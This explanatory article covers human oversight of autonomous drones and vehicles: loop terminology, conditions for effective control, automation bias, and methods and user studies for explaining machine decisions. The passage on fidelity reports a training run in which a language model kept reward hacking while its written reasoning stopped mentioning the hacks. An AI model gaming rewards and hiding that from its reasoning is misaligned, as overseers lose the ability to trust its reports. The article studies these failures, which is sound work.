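# Human control of autonomous systems: explanation on request, override, and what they cost

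## What human control of an autonomous system means

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions for some time without instructions from a person. Search drones, driverless taxis and some weapons are examples. Human control of such a system is, roughly, a person's ability to tell whether it is acting as it should and to change what it does if it is not. The operator is the person responsible for supervising one or more of these machines while they run. Operators usually exercise control through explanations on request, which are accounts of why the system acted or will act, and overrides, which are commands that take precedence over the system's own decisions.

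Suppose one operator is responsible for four small drones searching a river for a missing person. One drone descends and slows down because its vision software has classified the camera image as misty, and its rules call for flying lower and slower in mist so that the camera can still pick out a person. If there is mist, the operator should leave the drone alone, but if the software has mistaken glare for mist, the drone is using up its battery on too short a stretch of river. The mist, the drone's response and the operator's screen showing four drones come from *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), a study that used DroneResponse, a research system for emergency missions.

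### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Autonomy comes in degrees, and one machine can have more of it for some functions than for others. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) illustrates this with weapons. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, but people choose their targets, while the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun detects targets automatically and depends on people for the rest. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes DroneResponse, in which a drone's autonomy depends on its permissions. A drone that may start tracking a suspected victim without asking has more autonomy than one that must wait for confirmation. The operator can withdraw that permission during a mission, for instance when the vision model was not trained on that kind of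 weather.

The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the drone would report mist and keep its altitude until the operator approved the descent. With a human on the loop, the drone descends without waiting for approval while the operator watches and can intervene, which is how DroneResponse handles mist. With the human out of the loop, the drone would descend and nobody could intervene. The labels apply to particular decisions more than to whole machines, since the same drone can need approval to track a victim but not to change altitude.

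Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the "in the loop" metaphor confuses being informed with having control. Keeping someone "in the loop" only means passing on news, whereas a control loop carries commands back to the machine. They accept that a supervised robot has a real control loop. They object to using the phrase for decision systems that have none, because it reassures the public even though the person may have no evident effect on the outcome.

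Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms but define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution. This involvement is constitutive because it forms part of the decision. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. This involvement is corrective. The difference is easy to miss on a screen. One drone might display "Descend? Approve", another "Descending in ten seconds. Cancel?" If the operator has turned away to talk to the boat crew, the first drone stays where it is and the second descends. A widely used scale of automation levels puts these two designs on neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux think the person's role differs in kind between them.

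A person who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of every decision but not an overseer, because they check none of the decisions. Baum and Laux therefore tie oversight to the corrective role, and require that the overseer be prepared and able to intervene. They also address a difficult case for their definition, an operator who watches the descent, finds it correct and does nothing. The operator has made no causal difference to the descent, but Baum and Laux still count the watching as oversight because the operator would have stopped a faulty descent.

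### What control requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power over it, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. For someone supervising vehicles, it helps to divide the knowledge and power into five requirements: the operator must know what the system is doing, be able to judge whether that is right, have the authority to overrule it, have a working means of doing so, and have enough time. Any of these can be missing while the others are in place.

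A person supervising an autonomous system may not know what it is doing simply because too much happens at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which one or more drones changed their behaviour and the screen showed why. Even so, 83% of the students could not understand or validate all the simultaneous events. The students knew something about drones, but they were undergraduates looking at an early design, which the researchers then changed, so the figure does not measure how trained pilots would perform.

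An operator can also know exactly what the system is doing but have no basis for judging it. The usual example in the weapons debate is a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a United States delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation accepted that such an operator might still have control, but the operator has no control if control includes the ability to judge.

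Some driverless vehicle companies deliberately withhold authority from their remote staff. Waymo runs robotaxis, and its remote staff answer questions that the cars send them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that these staff do not monitor vehicles continuously and that the driving system can use or reject their advice. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, said in a letter that Senator Markey's office published that its specialists also supply information and advice while the driving system remains in control of the truck. Remote staff may therefore see that a vehicle is making a mistake and be unable to overrule it.

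In August 2010 the US Navy had full authority over an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter on a test flight in Maryland, but temporarily had no way to use it. Operators lost the radio link about 75 minutes after takeoff. The aircraft should then have returned to base automatically, but this fallback failed while the operators could not intervene. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft flew 32 km in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace near Washington, and that the operator regained control only after shifting to another ground station. The Navy found a software anomaly.

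On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counted over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes and at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. Two months later, Waymo said it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000. A car that waits for confirmation needs permission from remote staff, not just advice, and that evening there were far too few staff to handle the requests.

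The remaining conditions of Sterz and colleagues, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the operator. Operators lack self-control if they are exhausted, or if supervising a fleet is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They lack fitting intentions if they do not care, or if they have a second job with conflicting goals. Designers cannot guarantee either condition, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

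### Responsibility, trust and limits set in advance

Control concerns what a person can do, while responsibility concerns what others can fairly hold that person to, and the two do not always go together. A drunk driver who has lost control of the car by the time it crashes is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. An employer can also name someone as the responsible operator of a drone that the person could never have stopped. Sterz and colleagues link the two concepts closely. On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control make an overseer morally responsible, and effective oversight is this responsibility plus fitting intentions. People's own perceptions seem to follow a similar pattern. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than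 participants who had one.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and even a passenger with no controls can have it. It matters to operators because they cannot check everything. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, observe that trust guides people's reliance on automation when it is too complex to understand fully in practice. An operator who trusts a drone instead of checking it has, to that extent, stopped exercising control over it, perhaps sensibly.

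People can also shape a system's behaviour before it runs. A mission planner might set a minimum altitude to keep drones from descending into the trees, however their software classifies the weather. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, and count it as a form of human involvement at run time as long as people can revisit the limits after seeing how the system behaves. For some functions, it is the only form available. A car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust the distance at which it triggers. But a preset limit cannot determine whether a particular drone has met mist at a particular point on the river.

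### Meaningful human control

The best-known philosophical account of control gives the operator a smaller role than one might expect. "Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons and won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took their definition from the philosophy of free will, where Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. They count the machine as part of that mechanism and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

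Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Its behaviour would have to change if those reasons or facts changed, so getting the right result once is not enough. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The drone has the same problem if its mist detector reacts to brightness. It will descend correctly in mist, but also over sunlit water on a clear day.

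Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may hold them to account for those effects. The same person must understand both. Suppose the engineer who trained the mist detector knows that it is poor over water but assumes that operators will check it, while the operator accepts the duty to check but thinks the detector is reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar military case involving programmers and commanders, and conclude that nobody satisfies the condition.

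Their account is more permissive than a list of requirements for the operator. The person who understands the system may be a designer who is asleep when the drone descends, and in principle a machine that nobody is watching could be under meaningful human control. Meeting the account's conditions does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. The account also does not specify whose reasons count in a given case. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers could use it.

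### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Human-factors researchers call much of what the operator has to know "situational awareness". IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will come next. The drone's operator could easily notice the descent without knowing that a mist reading caused it or foreseeing that, at the new speed, the battery will not last to the end of the search area.

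Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. For example, an operator may accept the label "mist" even though the video shows a clear river. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for operators to attend to something else, and that a long run without bad consequences can make them careless. Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities, as when an operator halts every drone that reports mist. An operator with calibrated trust avoids both by relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

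In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that good automation makes human control harder. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. As the system improves, the operator intervenes less often, but the remaining interventions are the difficult ones, and manual skill fades without use. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plant operators used to come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

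Bainbridge's paper also argues that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can compensate for a developing fault, so the results may look acceptable until it is too late to correct the fault. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

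### The argument for explanations and overrides

The case for giving operators both tools rests on three premises:

1. A person who can learn the system's reasons can judge its actions.
2. A person who can judge the system's actions and stop it controls it.
3. That control is worth what it costs.

The reasons a system gives may not be the real ones, and the operator may have nothing to check them against. The drone's display may show "mist" whatever feature of the image triggered the descent. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has learned what a deteriorating patient looks like from years of using the same alert system that the clinician is supposed to correct. An operator who sees the river only through the drone's camera has a milder version of this problem.

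An operator may correctly judge that a system should be stopped but do so too late, or the command to stop may not reach the system, as with the Fire Scout. Stopping may also be the wrong response. Bainbridge noted that operators can simply shut down some processes but have to stabilise others, such as an aircraft in flight.

Doubts about whether human control is worthwhile rest partly on evidence. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and where the AI was the stronger partner. Average performance isn't enough to judge a stop button, which exists for rare disasters. But human involvement has drawbacks in both ordinary use and emergencies. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's practice of having its cars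 ask a person first helped to block the streets. The company responded with software updates meant to let its cars proceed more decisively.

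## What an explanation on request is and how a drone produces one

The case for human control starts from the premise that a person who can learn a system's reasons can judge its actions. An explanation on request is the most direct way to learn them. Agrawal and colleagues want drones to provide one whenever a person asks. It has three parts: what the drone knew when it made the decision, the decision itself, and a rationale that a person can understand. For the drone over the river, these would be the mist reading, the descent, and the need to keep a person visible to the camera.

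The explanation has to describe the situation at the time of the decision. If the operator asks two minutes after the descent, the mist may have cleared, and an answer based on the drone's current readings would describe the wrong situation. The system therefore has to save the information it had at the time, even if nobody ever asks for it.

Operators have other sources of information that resemble explanations on request. A status display gives a drone's altitude, position and battery level, so it would show that the drone had dropped from 30 metres to 15 but not why. A log kept for investigators may contain everything needed to work out the reason, but an operator with four drones in the air has no time to piece it together. A confidence score, such as 0.91 for mist, measures how strongly the classifier favours a label, and glare can also produce a high score for mist. A pushed explanation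 may have the same content as an explanation on request, but the system shows it without being asked.

### What an operator can ask

*Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Krivic and Canal, 2024) distinguishes questions about why a robot failed from contrastive questions, which ask why it took one path instead of another that the person expected. A supervisor also needs to know what the robot will do next and what would change its behaviour. The table gives answers to four such questions for the drone in mist, using invented figures.

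| Question | Answer | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the drone descend? | The classifier labelled the image as mist at 14:32, and the rule for mist is to search from 15 metres. | The event and the rule that it triggered |
| Why didn't it stay at 30 metres? | From 30 metres in mist, the camera would probably miss a person in the water. | An estimate of how the alternative would have turned out |
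| What would change its behaviour? | It will climb again after 20 seconds of clear images, or if the operator marks the mist report as wrong. | The conditions for leaving the current state |
| What will it do next? | It will continue at 3 metres per second and turn back for lack of battery 400 metres before the end of its stretch. | The current plan and a battery forecast |

The contrastive question is harder to answer than the plain "why", because the system has to work out the consequences of something that never happened. But it is more precise. The plain question "Why did the drone descend?" could mean "why didn't it stay up?", "why didn't it fly around the mist?" or "why did this drone descend when its neighbour didn't?", and each needs a different answer.

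### Reading the answer off the state machine

The simplest method is to build the explanation from a record saved by the software that made the decision. Each DroneResponse drone has a state machine, which lists the states the drone can be in, such as searching or tracking, and the conditions for moving between them. When the weather classifier detects mist, the state machine looks up the matching transition, changes the altitude and speed, and can save a record of what it did. If the operator asks why, a template turns the record into a sentence. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang built their explanations from the event, the drone's action and the reason for it. In the design by Agrawal and colleagues, the component that makes a decision also outputs a rationale, which other software can later make readable.

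For each transition, the drone needs to record the time, the old and new states, the triggering event, the classifier's score, the threshold, the drone's permissions and the software version. This record is a line or two of text, so it uses little storage or radio capacity. Producing an explanation also adds little computation on board, because the classifier and state machine have to run there anyway and a computer on the ground can turn the record into a sentence.

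The explanation accurately reports what the state machine did, because the record comes from the transition that changed the flight, but it traces the cause back only to the classifier's label. If the classifier has mistaken glare for mist, the explanation will still be "mist detected". Agrawal and Cleland-Huang partly addressed this by adding relevant video frames to the explanation box, so that an operator can look for the mist without searching elsewhere on the screen.

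The record can also mislead about the state machine itself. Suppose mist and a local altitude limit both require the drone to fly lower within the same second, and the software saves only the event that arrived first. The operator corrects the mist report and is puzzled when the drone stays low. If the rationale is a fixed sentence that a developer wrote in advance, someone may later change the rule and forget to update the sentence, so the screen will keep showing the old reason.

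### Comparing the plan with the one the operator expected

When a state machine controls the drone, an operator who asks "why didn't it stay at 30 metres?" can get an answer only if somebody prepared one, whereas planning software can compute it. The software has a model of the task, made up of the starting situation, the goal, the available actions and a penalty for each action. It searches this model for the plan that reaches the goal with the lowest total penalty. The operator also has a model of the task, mostly in their head and often out of date.

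*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, starts from the idea that a robot's plan puzzles people when their model differs from the robot's. In the paper's example, a robot explores a damaged building while a commander waits outside with a map from before the disaster. Rubble has blocked some paths and opened others, so the robot's route may look absurd on the commander's map. Model reconciliation means updating the commander's model until the route makes sense.

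Let R be the robot's model and H the operator's model of the same task. The robot's plan, π\*, is the cheapest plan in R but not in H. An explanation is a set of changes, E, to the operator's model. Chakraborti and colleagues call it complete if

cost(π\*, H + E) = min over all plans π of cost(π, H + E),

which means that the robot's plan is optimal once the operator has accepted the changes. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that achieves this.

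Suppose the drone's model of the river search differs from the operator's in four ways: there is mist at the bend, the wind is stronger, the rescue boat has moved, and the battery is slightly lower. In the operator's model the air is clear, so the best plan is to fly high, where the camera covers a wide strip. Once the operator adds the mist, the drone can no longer spot a person from high up, and the best plan is to fly low and slow. The other three differences don't change which plan is best. The minimally complete explanation is therefore "there is mist at the bend".

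To find it, the software can list the differences between the models, apply them to H in sets, starting with the smallest, and run the planner on each modified version until the drone's plan ranks best. In the worst case, a plain search through 20 differences would try more than a million combinations, so it should run on a computer on the ground. The drone has to save its plan and the model it used: the map, weather, battery level and goal at the time. It has no direct record of the operator's model, so the system must estimate that from what the operator has seen and entered.

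Chakraborti and colleagues point out that sending every difference, though simpler, can use too much bandwidth and overwhelm the operator with irrelevant facts. A shorter alternative, the plan patch, covers only the actions that appear in the plan. It shows that the drone can carry out the plan, but may not show why the plan is better than the operator's alternative. People seem to find minimally complete explanations natural when they have to be brief. When the researchers asked ten participants to explain plans to a teammate with as little information as necessary, most gave explanations of this kind.

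Over a long mission, a later explanation can undermine an earlier minimal one. For example, an operator who has accepted the mist as the reason for the descent might later ask why the drone is searching in the dark and learn that it has a thermal camera. The descent now looks wrong again, because a thermal camera might see through mist from higher up. To justify it, the system has to add that this camera can't pick out a cold body in cold water. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a stricter kind, the minimally monotonic explanation, which remains valid whatever the system explains later. The drone can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing the plan that the operator expects. But if there really is mist, a drone that stays high to match those expectations may fly past the missing person.

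A more serious problem with model reconciliation is that it treats the robot's model as correct. If the drone's classifier mistakes glare for mist, the drone's model is wrong and the operator's is right. The method will then produce a short, logically valid explanation that replaces the operator's true belief with a false one. Model reconciliation also justifies a plan without describing how the software arrived at it. A drone that descended because of a fixed rule and a drone that compared a thousand plans could have the same explanation, as long as descending was optimal in both models.

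*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cases where the system is unsure what the person believes. In its example, an office robot takes a long route through corridor B, and a supervisor who thinks corridor A is clear asks why. Heavy foot traffic and maintenance work would each make the choice more understandable. The method looks for explanations that make the robot's choice more probable and a conflict with the supervisor's beliefs less probable. This should help when the supervisor is mistaken, but when the robot is mistaken, an explanation chosen to avoid conflict could hide the disagreement that the supervisor needs to hear about.

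### Explaining a learned policy

Some robots act on a learned policy, typically a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs actions. Training shapes the network's behaviour, so the network may contain no rule about mist that a person could read.

One approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the policy. Engineers collect many situations and the action the policy chose in each, then fit a readable model, such as a decision tree with a few dozen branches. When the operator asks about the descent, the software follows the tree to the branch for that situation and reports the conditions along the way, perhaps "low contrast and altitude above 20 metres". The drone needs to save only the readings the tree uses and the action it took, and running the tree takes almost no computing power.

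However, the tree is a separate model from the policy, and their agreement is usually measured as an average. Suppose they agree in 98% of 10,000 recorded situations. The 200 disagreements may be scattered at random, or they may include nearly every case of sunlight on water, which the operator is likely to ask about. Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the two respond to the same features. If the misty images in the recordings were also the bright ones, a tree that checks for low contrast would match a policy that reacts to brightness, but the two would make different decisions on a clear, bright day.

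Another approach is to mark the inputs that mattered. The software covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again and colours the patches whose removal changed the output most. This requires the original image and the exact version of the network. It may also take hundreds of runs, so the drone would ideally send the image to a computer on the ground. The result shows which patches affected the output, but not why. If a patch of water is highlighted, the network could have reacted to mist over the river or to glare on it. The method can also miss important patches. If either of two patches would have been enough to trigger the descent, covering them one at a time doesn't change the output, so both look unimportant.

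Experiments on the whole drone can reveal more about causes. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, a system in which users choose which of two AI-controlled drones should deliver supplies in mountainous terrain. COGLE compares what the two drones do on a mission and marks the risks on a map. Its answers to "why" draw on each drone's competencies, which the researchers determined through counterfactual experiments, in which they changed the conditions and observed what happened. For the river, an engineer could similarly run the policy in simulation with mist, with glare, with both and with neither. If the simulated drone descends whenever there is glare, with or without mist, then mist isn't the reason, although a simulator that draws glare badly could give the wrong result.

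### Having a language model write the answer

Templates and trees can answer only the questions their designers planned for. A language model can accept a question in the operator's own words, read the flight data and write a reply. Developers already use these models for related work. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) lists summaries of drone status, logs and sensor data among the models' uses, and gives the example of a daily disaster report drawn from the logs of several drones.

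In some systems, a language model also makes the decisions. *AerialClaw* (2026) describes an open-source framework in which the model receives the mission, a summary of what the drone perceives, the state of the world and the history so far. The model outputs a structured record that names the next skill and its settings, and the software validates this record before the drone acts. A person can see from the record exactly what the model chose, but it is harder to learn why, because any reason the model writes is more output from the same process.

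In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) show how inconsistent such output can be. They told a model that a missing cyclist had been riding a red bike and asked whether a damaged blue one was relevant. One reply ruled the bike out because the color didn't match. Another reply to the same question called it relevant despite the difference, since the damage suggested an accident. Either reply would sound reasonable to an operator who saw only that one.

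The search system CAIRN makes the model's reasoning part of the decision. When a drone finds a red hat in a lake, the model rates the hat's relevance to the missing child and gives a rationale. The model then receives both in its next prompt and states what they imply for the search. In response to a later prompt, it proposes a strategy. A different rationale could therefore change the plan, whereas an explanation that a model makes up after the event could not. But the rationale may still misdescribe how the model arrived at the rating.

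The last part of CAIRN's decision is arithmetic that software can explain exactly. The system gives each search strategy a probability. If a clue supports a strategy with strength α, the system multiplies that strategy's probability by 1 + α, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With a strength of 0.8, a waterways search at 30% rises to about 44%. An operator who asks why the drones have moved to the shoreline can see the clue, its strength and the calculation. But the operator can't learn from the calculation why the language model made the judgements that went into it. The model named the waterways search as the strategy to follow, and it rated the hat's relevance and the confidence in what the hat implied, which both affect the strength.

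To explain a language model's part in a decision, the system must save the complete prompt, including any retrieved documents, and the output, model version and settings, because asking the model again later could produce a different answer. CAIRN's drones run their own planner on board but use separate reasoning services for the language model, so a drone that loses contact with those services may also lose its ability to answer requests for an explanation.

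### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the action, regardless of whether the explanation is true of the world. "The classifier reported mist" can be a faithful explanation even if there is only glare, and it is very useful to an operator who can see on the video that the river is clear. If the policy reacts to brightness but a language model writes "because of the mist", the explanation is unfaithful even if there happens to be mist. An operator who checks the video will find mist and trust the drone a little more, although the drone will still descend over sunlit water on the next clear day.

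The operator in this example did everything right. People can compare an explanation with the river, but they can't see the computation it is supposed to describe. Developers have a similar problem in training, because they would have to know a model's real reasons to reward it for giving them. It is much easier to reward explanations that read well, or to penalise ones that mention something undesirable.

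Google saw by accident what can happen when training penalises a language model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which this reasoning was penalised for "reward hacks", ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of the hacks at the beginning of training and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, so the reasoning looked better as the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

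This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, and the text was reasoning during training rather than a reply to an operator. But a drone company could easily create the same pressure by training its model on operators' ratings of explanations. Cheng (2026), quoting Google's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model with more control over that text can more easily write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

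Exact calculations can catch some false explanations when the task is small and well defined. The method in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) starts with a formal model that lists every state of a task, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. A program called a model checker then computes V(s), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from state s, and Q(s, a), the same probability if the agent first takes action a. In a river search, s might be "at the bend, 30 metres up, in mist, with 60% battery". Comparing Q for descending with Q for staying up would show which is better and by how much, and so whether a claim that descending was the best choice is true.

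Gross and Spieker tested language models on ten kinds of question, such as which action is worst, which of two states is safer, and whether a group of states includes a dead end from which the goal can't be reached. They used seven tasks, including crossing a slippery grid and controlling the water level behind a dam, and selected hard cases. Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, passed 85% of them. Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, below the 51% for random answers. Qwen3.5's pass rate ranged from 99% on a river-crossing puzzle to 59% on a scheduling task. Questions about worst actions and dead ends, which matter a great deal to somebody deciding whether to stop a drone, were among the hardest overall.

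An explanation usually contains several claims of this kind. If each of four claims had an 85% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all four would be right only 52% of the time. Easier questions or stronger models would raise that figure. Gross and Spieker caution that results from three open-weight models may not carry over to proprietary ones.

Gross and Spieker's test covers only part of fidelity. It compares a model's answers with the best possible behaviour in the environment, and they acknowledge that a model can pass even if its wording doesn't reflect the computation that caused its action. For example, a model might correctly state that descending is best in mist, but give that as the reason for a descent that glare caused. They regard passing as necessary for faithful explanations, which seems right for explanations that appeal to what is safe or best. However,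 the test requires a formal model of the environment, such as the river, and nobody has one for most real flights.

A more direct test is to remove the supposed cause and run the decision again. If the explanation for a descent was mist, an engineer can edit the mist out of the saved image without changing its brightness and check whether the software still commands a descent. If it does, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The test requires the original inputs and software that gives the same output each time for the same inputs, and it would be hard for an operator to run mid-flight. For live use, it is safer to take the reason from the component that made the decision, use a language model only to reword it, and keep the original record available for comparison.

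### Waiting for a question or pushing the answer

An explanation on request takes none of the operator's attention until they ask for it. It can also be more relevant, because the system can infer something from the question about how the operator understands the situation. An operator who asks why the drone didn't stay at 30 metres evidently thinks it could have searched properly from there. A system that offers explanations unprompted has to predict what the operator will find puzzling.

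People tend to ask why when they see something they didn't expect, so the operator must first notice something odd. An operator who is watching another drone, or who doesn't know how high this one should be flying, won't be surprised when it descends. If the drone mistakes glittering water for mist, its descent may also look just like the correct one it made in real mist an hour earlier. The operator may therefore ask about harmless oddities and miss a serious error.

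This is a good argument for pushing at least some explanations, and DroneResponse does so. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang mention two earlier systems that answered people's questions in dialogue, but thought drone missions were too autonomous and time-sensitive to rely on requests. Most of the students who tried their first design found that it pushed too much. They then limited the full explanation box to decisions in which the drone's confidence was below a threshold. For the rest, a coloured border showed that a drone was acting autonomously.

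Using confidence this way saves the operator's attention, but it withholds detail when the drone is confident and wrong. In one of the paper's scripted missions, a drone reported nonexistent mist with high confidence, so the screen left out the detailed explanation. A better trigger would take account of the consequences of an error. A drone that abandons half its search area should send the operator a message even if its classifier reports 99% confidence.

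The two approaches also work together. DroneResponse's revised screen puts a few words about the event and the action next to the drone's icon, and a designer could provide everything else on request. The operator would then only have to decide whether "mist, flying lower" sounds right, without having to spot the descent first. Halilovic and colleagues would let the robot plan its explanations along with its movements and adjust the detail and length of each explanation to what a particular person probably prefers.

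Requests also depend on a working two-way radio link. If the drone drops behind a ridge and the link fails, the operator can't ask it anything. If the drone sent a short message before descending, the operator would at least know why it might be late coming back.

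## Do explanations improve understanding and trust?

An explanation can affect an operator in several ways, and researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another. Suppose the drone over the river reports mist and descends. The operator may like getting the message and feel more in control. The operator may also understand what caused the descent and what the drone will do next. And the operator may rely on the drone correctly, leaving it alone if there is mist and intervening if there is only glare.

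The premise that people can judge a system's actions if they can learn its reasons is a claim about whether they rely on the system correctly. Comprehension helps, but an operator who knows exactly why a drone descended can still fail to notice that the reason is false. Trust ratings alone are even weaker evidence of correct reliance, because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

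### Liking, comprehension and felt control

In 2020, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 technology students a simulation of drones delivering parcels (*Human-agent Explainability*). Eleven students saw no explanations, eight saw every explanation the drones produced, and eight saw only those above a priority threshold. The students then rated their own understanding on a five-point scale, and the median was 4 with explanations and 3 without. In the last scene, which had ten drones, the students who saw every explanation were more likely to complain of too much detail. They also tended to be more confident that one viewing had been enough, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison relied on how well informed the students felt and didn't test whether they were right.

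A larger experiment did include such a check. In *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021) divided 90 volunteers into three groups of 30, who watched the same videos of delivery drones. Everyone got explanations, so the experiment compares ways of selecting and wording them. The first group's explanations were filtered by fixed priorities. The second group had an adaptive filter, which passes on fewer or simpler messages as the number of messages grows. The third group had the adaptive filter and also received contrastive explanations when something unusual happened, such as a drone skipping a nearby parcel because the drone needed charging. The volunteers then estimated how many parcels the drones had delivered and how many unexpected problems had occurred. The table gives the average answers.

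| Explanations shown | Parcels reported (30 delivered) | Problems reported (12 occurred) | Own rating of understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, fixed filter | 15.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Plain, adaptive filter | 20.1 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Plain and contrastive, adaptive filter | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.2 |

The form of the explanations seems to have considerably affected what people noticed. Their ratings of their own understanding also rose, but these were too high, since the group with the best explanations rated itself 4.2 out of 5 and still missed about a third of the problems. Counting problems also requires only a fairly shallow understanding, because a viewer can count a low battery without knowing what the drone will do about it. The contrastive explanations may not explain the last group's results, because its ratings weren't significantly better than those of the group with only the adaptive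 filter. None of the three versions clearly affected trust.

People's sense of control can stay the same even when they understand a system better. In Zhang's (2022) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, 34 people supervised a simulated ground rescue robot. They set priorities among the victims' characteristics, such as how badly hurt someone was, and the robot then chose whom to rescue. For half of the participants, the robot also explained which victim it would rescue next, which characteristic had decided this, and whom it would have chosen under different priorities.

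Zhang paused the task and asked participants about the situation. People with explanations scored 41 out of 100 on average, against 30 for people without them. On questions about what would happen next, they scored 40 against 26. Yet the two groups felt almost equally in control (3.10 out of 5 with explanations and 3.12 without), possibly because the explanations gave people nothing new to do, since the robot went on applying the priorities they had already set. A group of 34 is also too small to rule out a modest effect. Across both groups, people who understood the situation better tended to feel more in control, as did people who often played computer games.

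About three quarters of the people who had received explanations thought these would help them set their priorities next time. The explanations also improved comprehension scores, though the scores were still low, but they did not seem to help when people were asked about control. A designer who used only one of these measures could therefore reach a different conclusion about whether the explanations worked.

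### Following several drones at once

Zhang's participants watched one robot that behaved as designed. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang set a harder task, with four drones on the screen, some of which were wrong about what they saw. After revising their DroneResponse screen, they analysed answers from 78 crowd workers recruited through the online marketplace MTurk and from seven experts, including pilots, developers and computer-vision researchers. They had discarded answers from another 31 workers as vague or irrelevant, so the remaining workers were probably more attentive than the original group.

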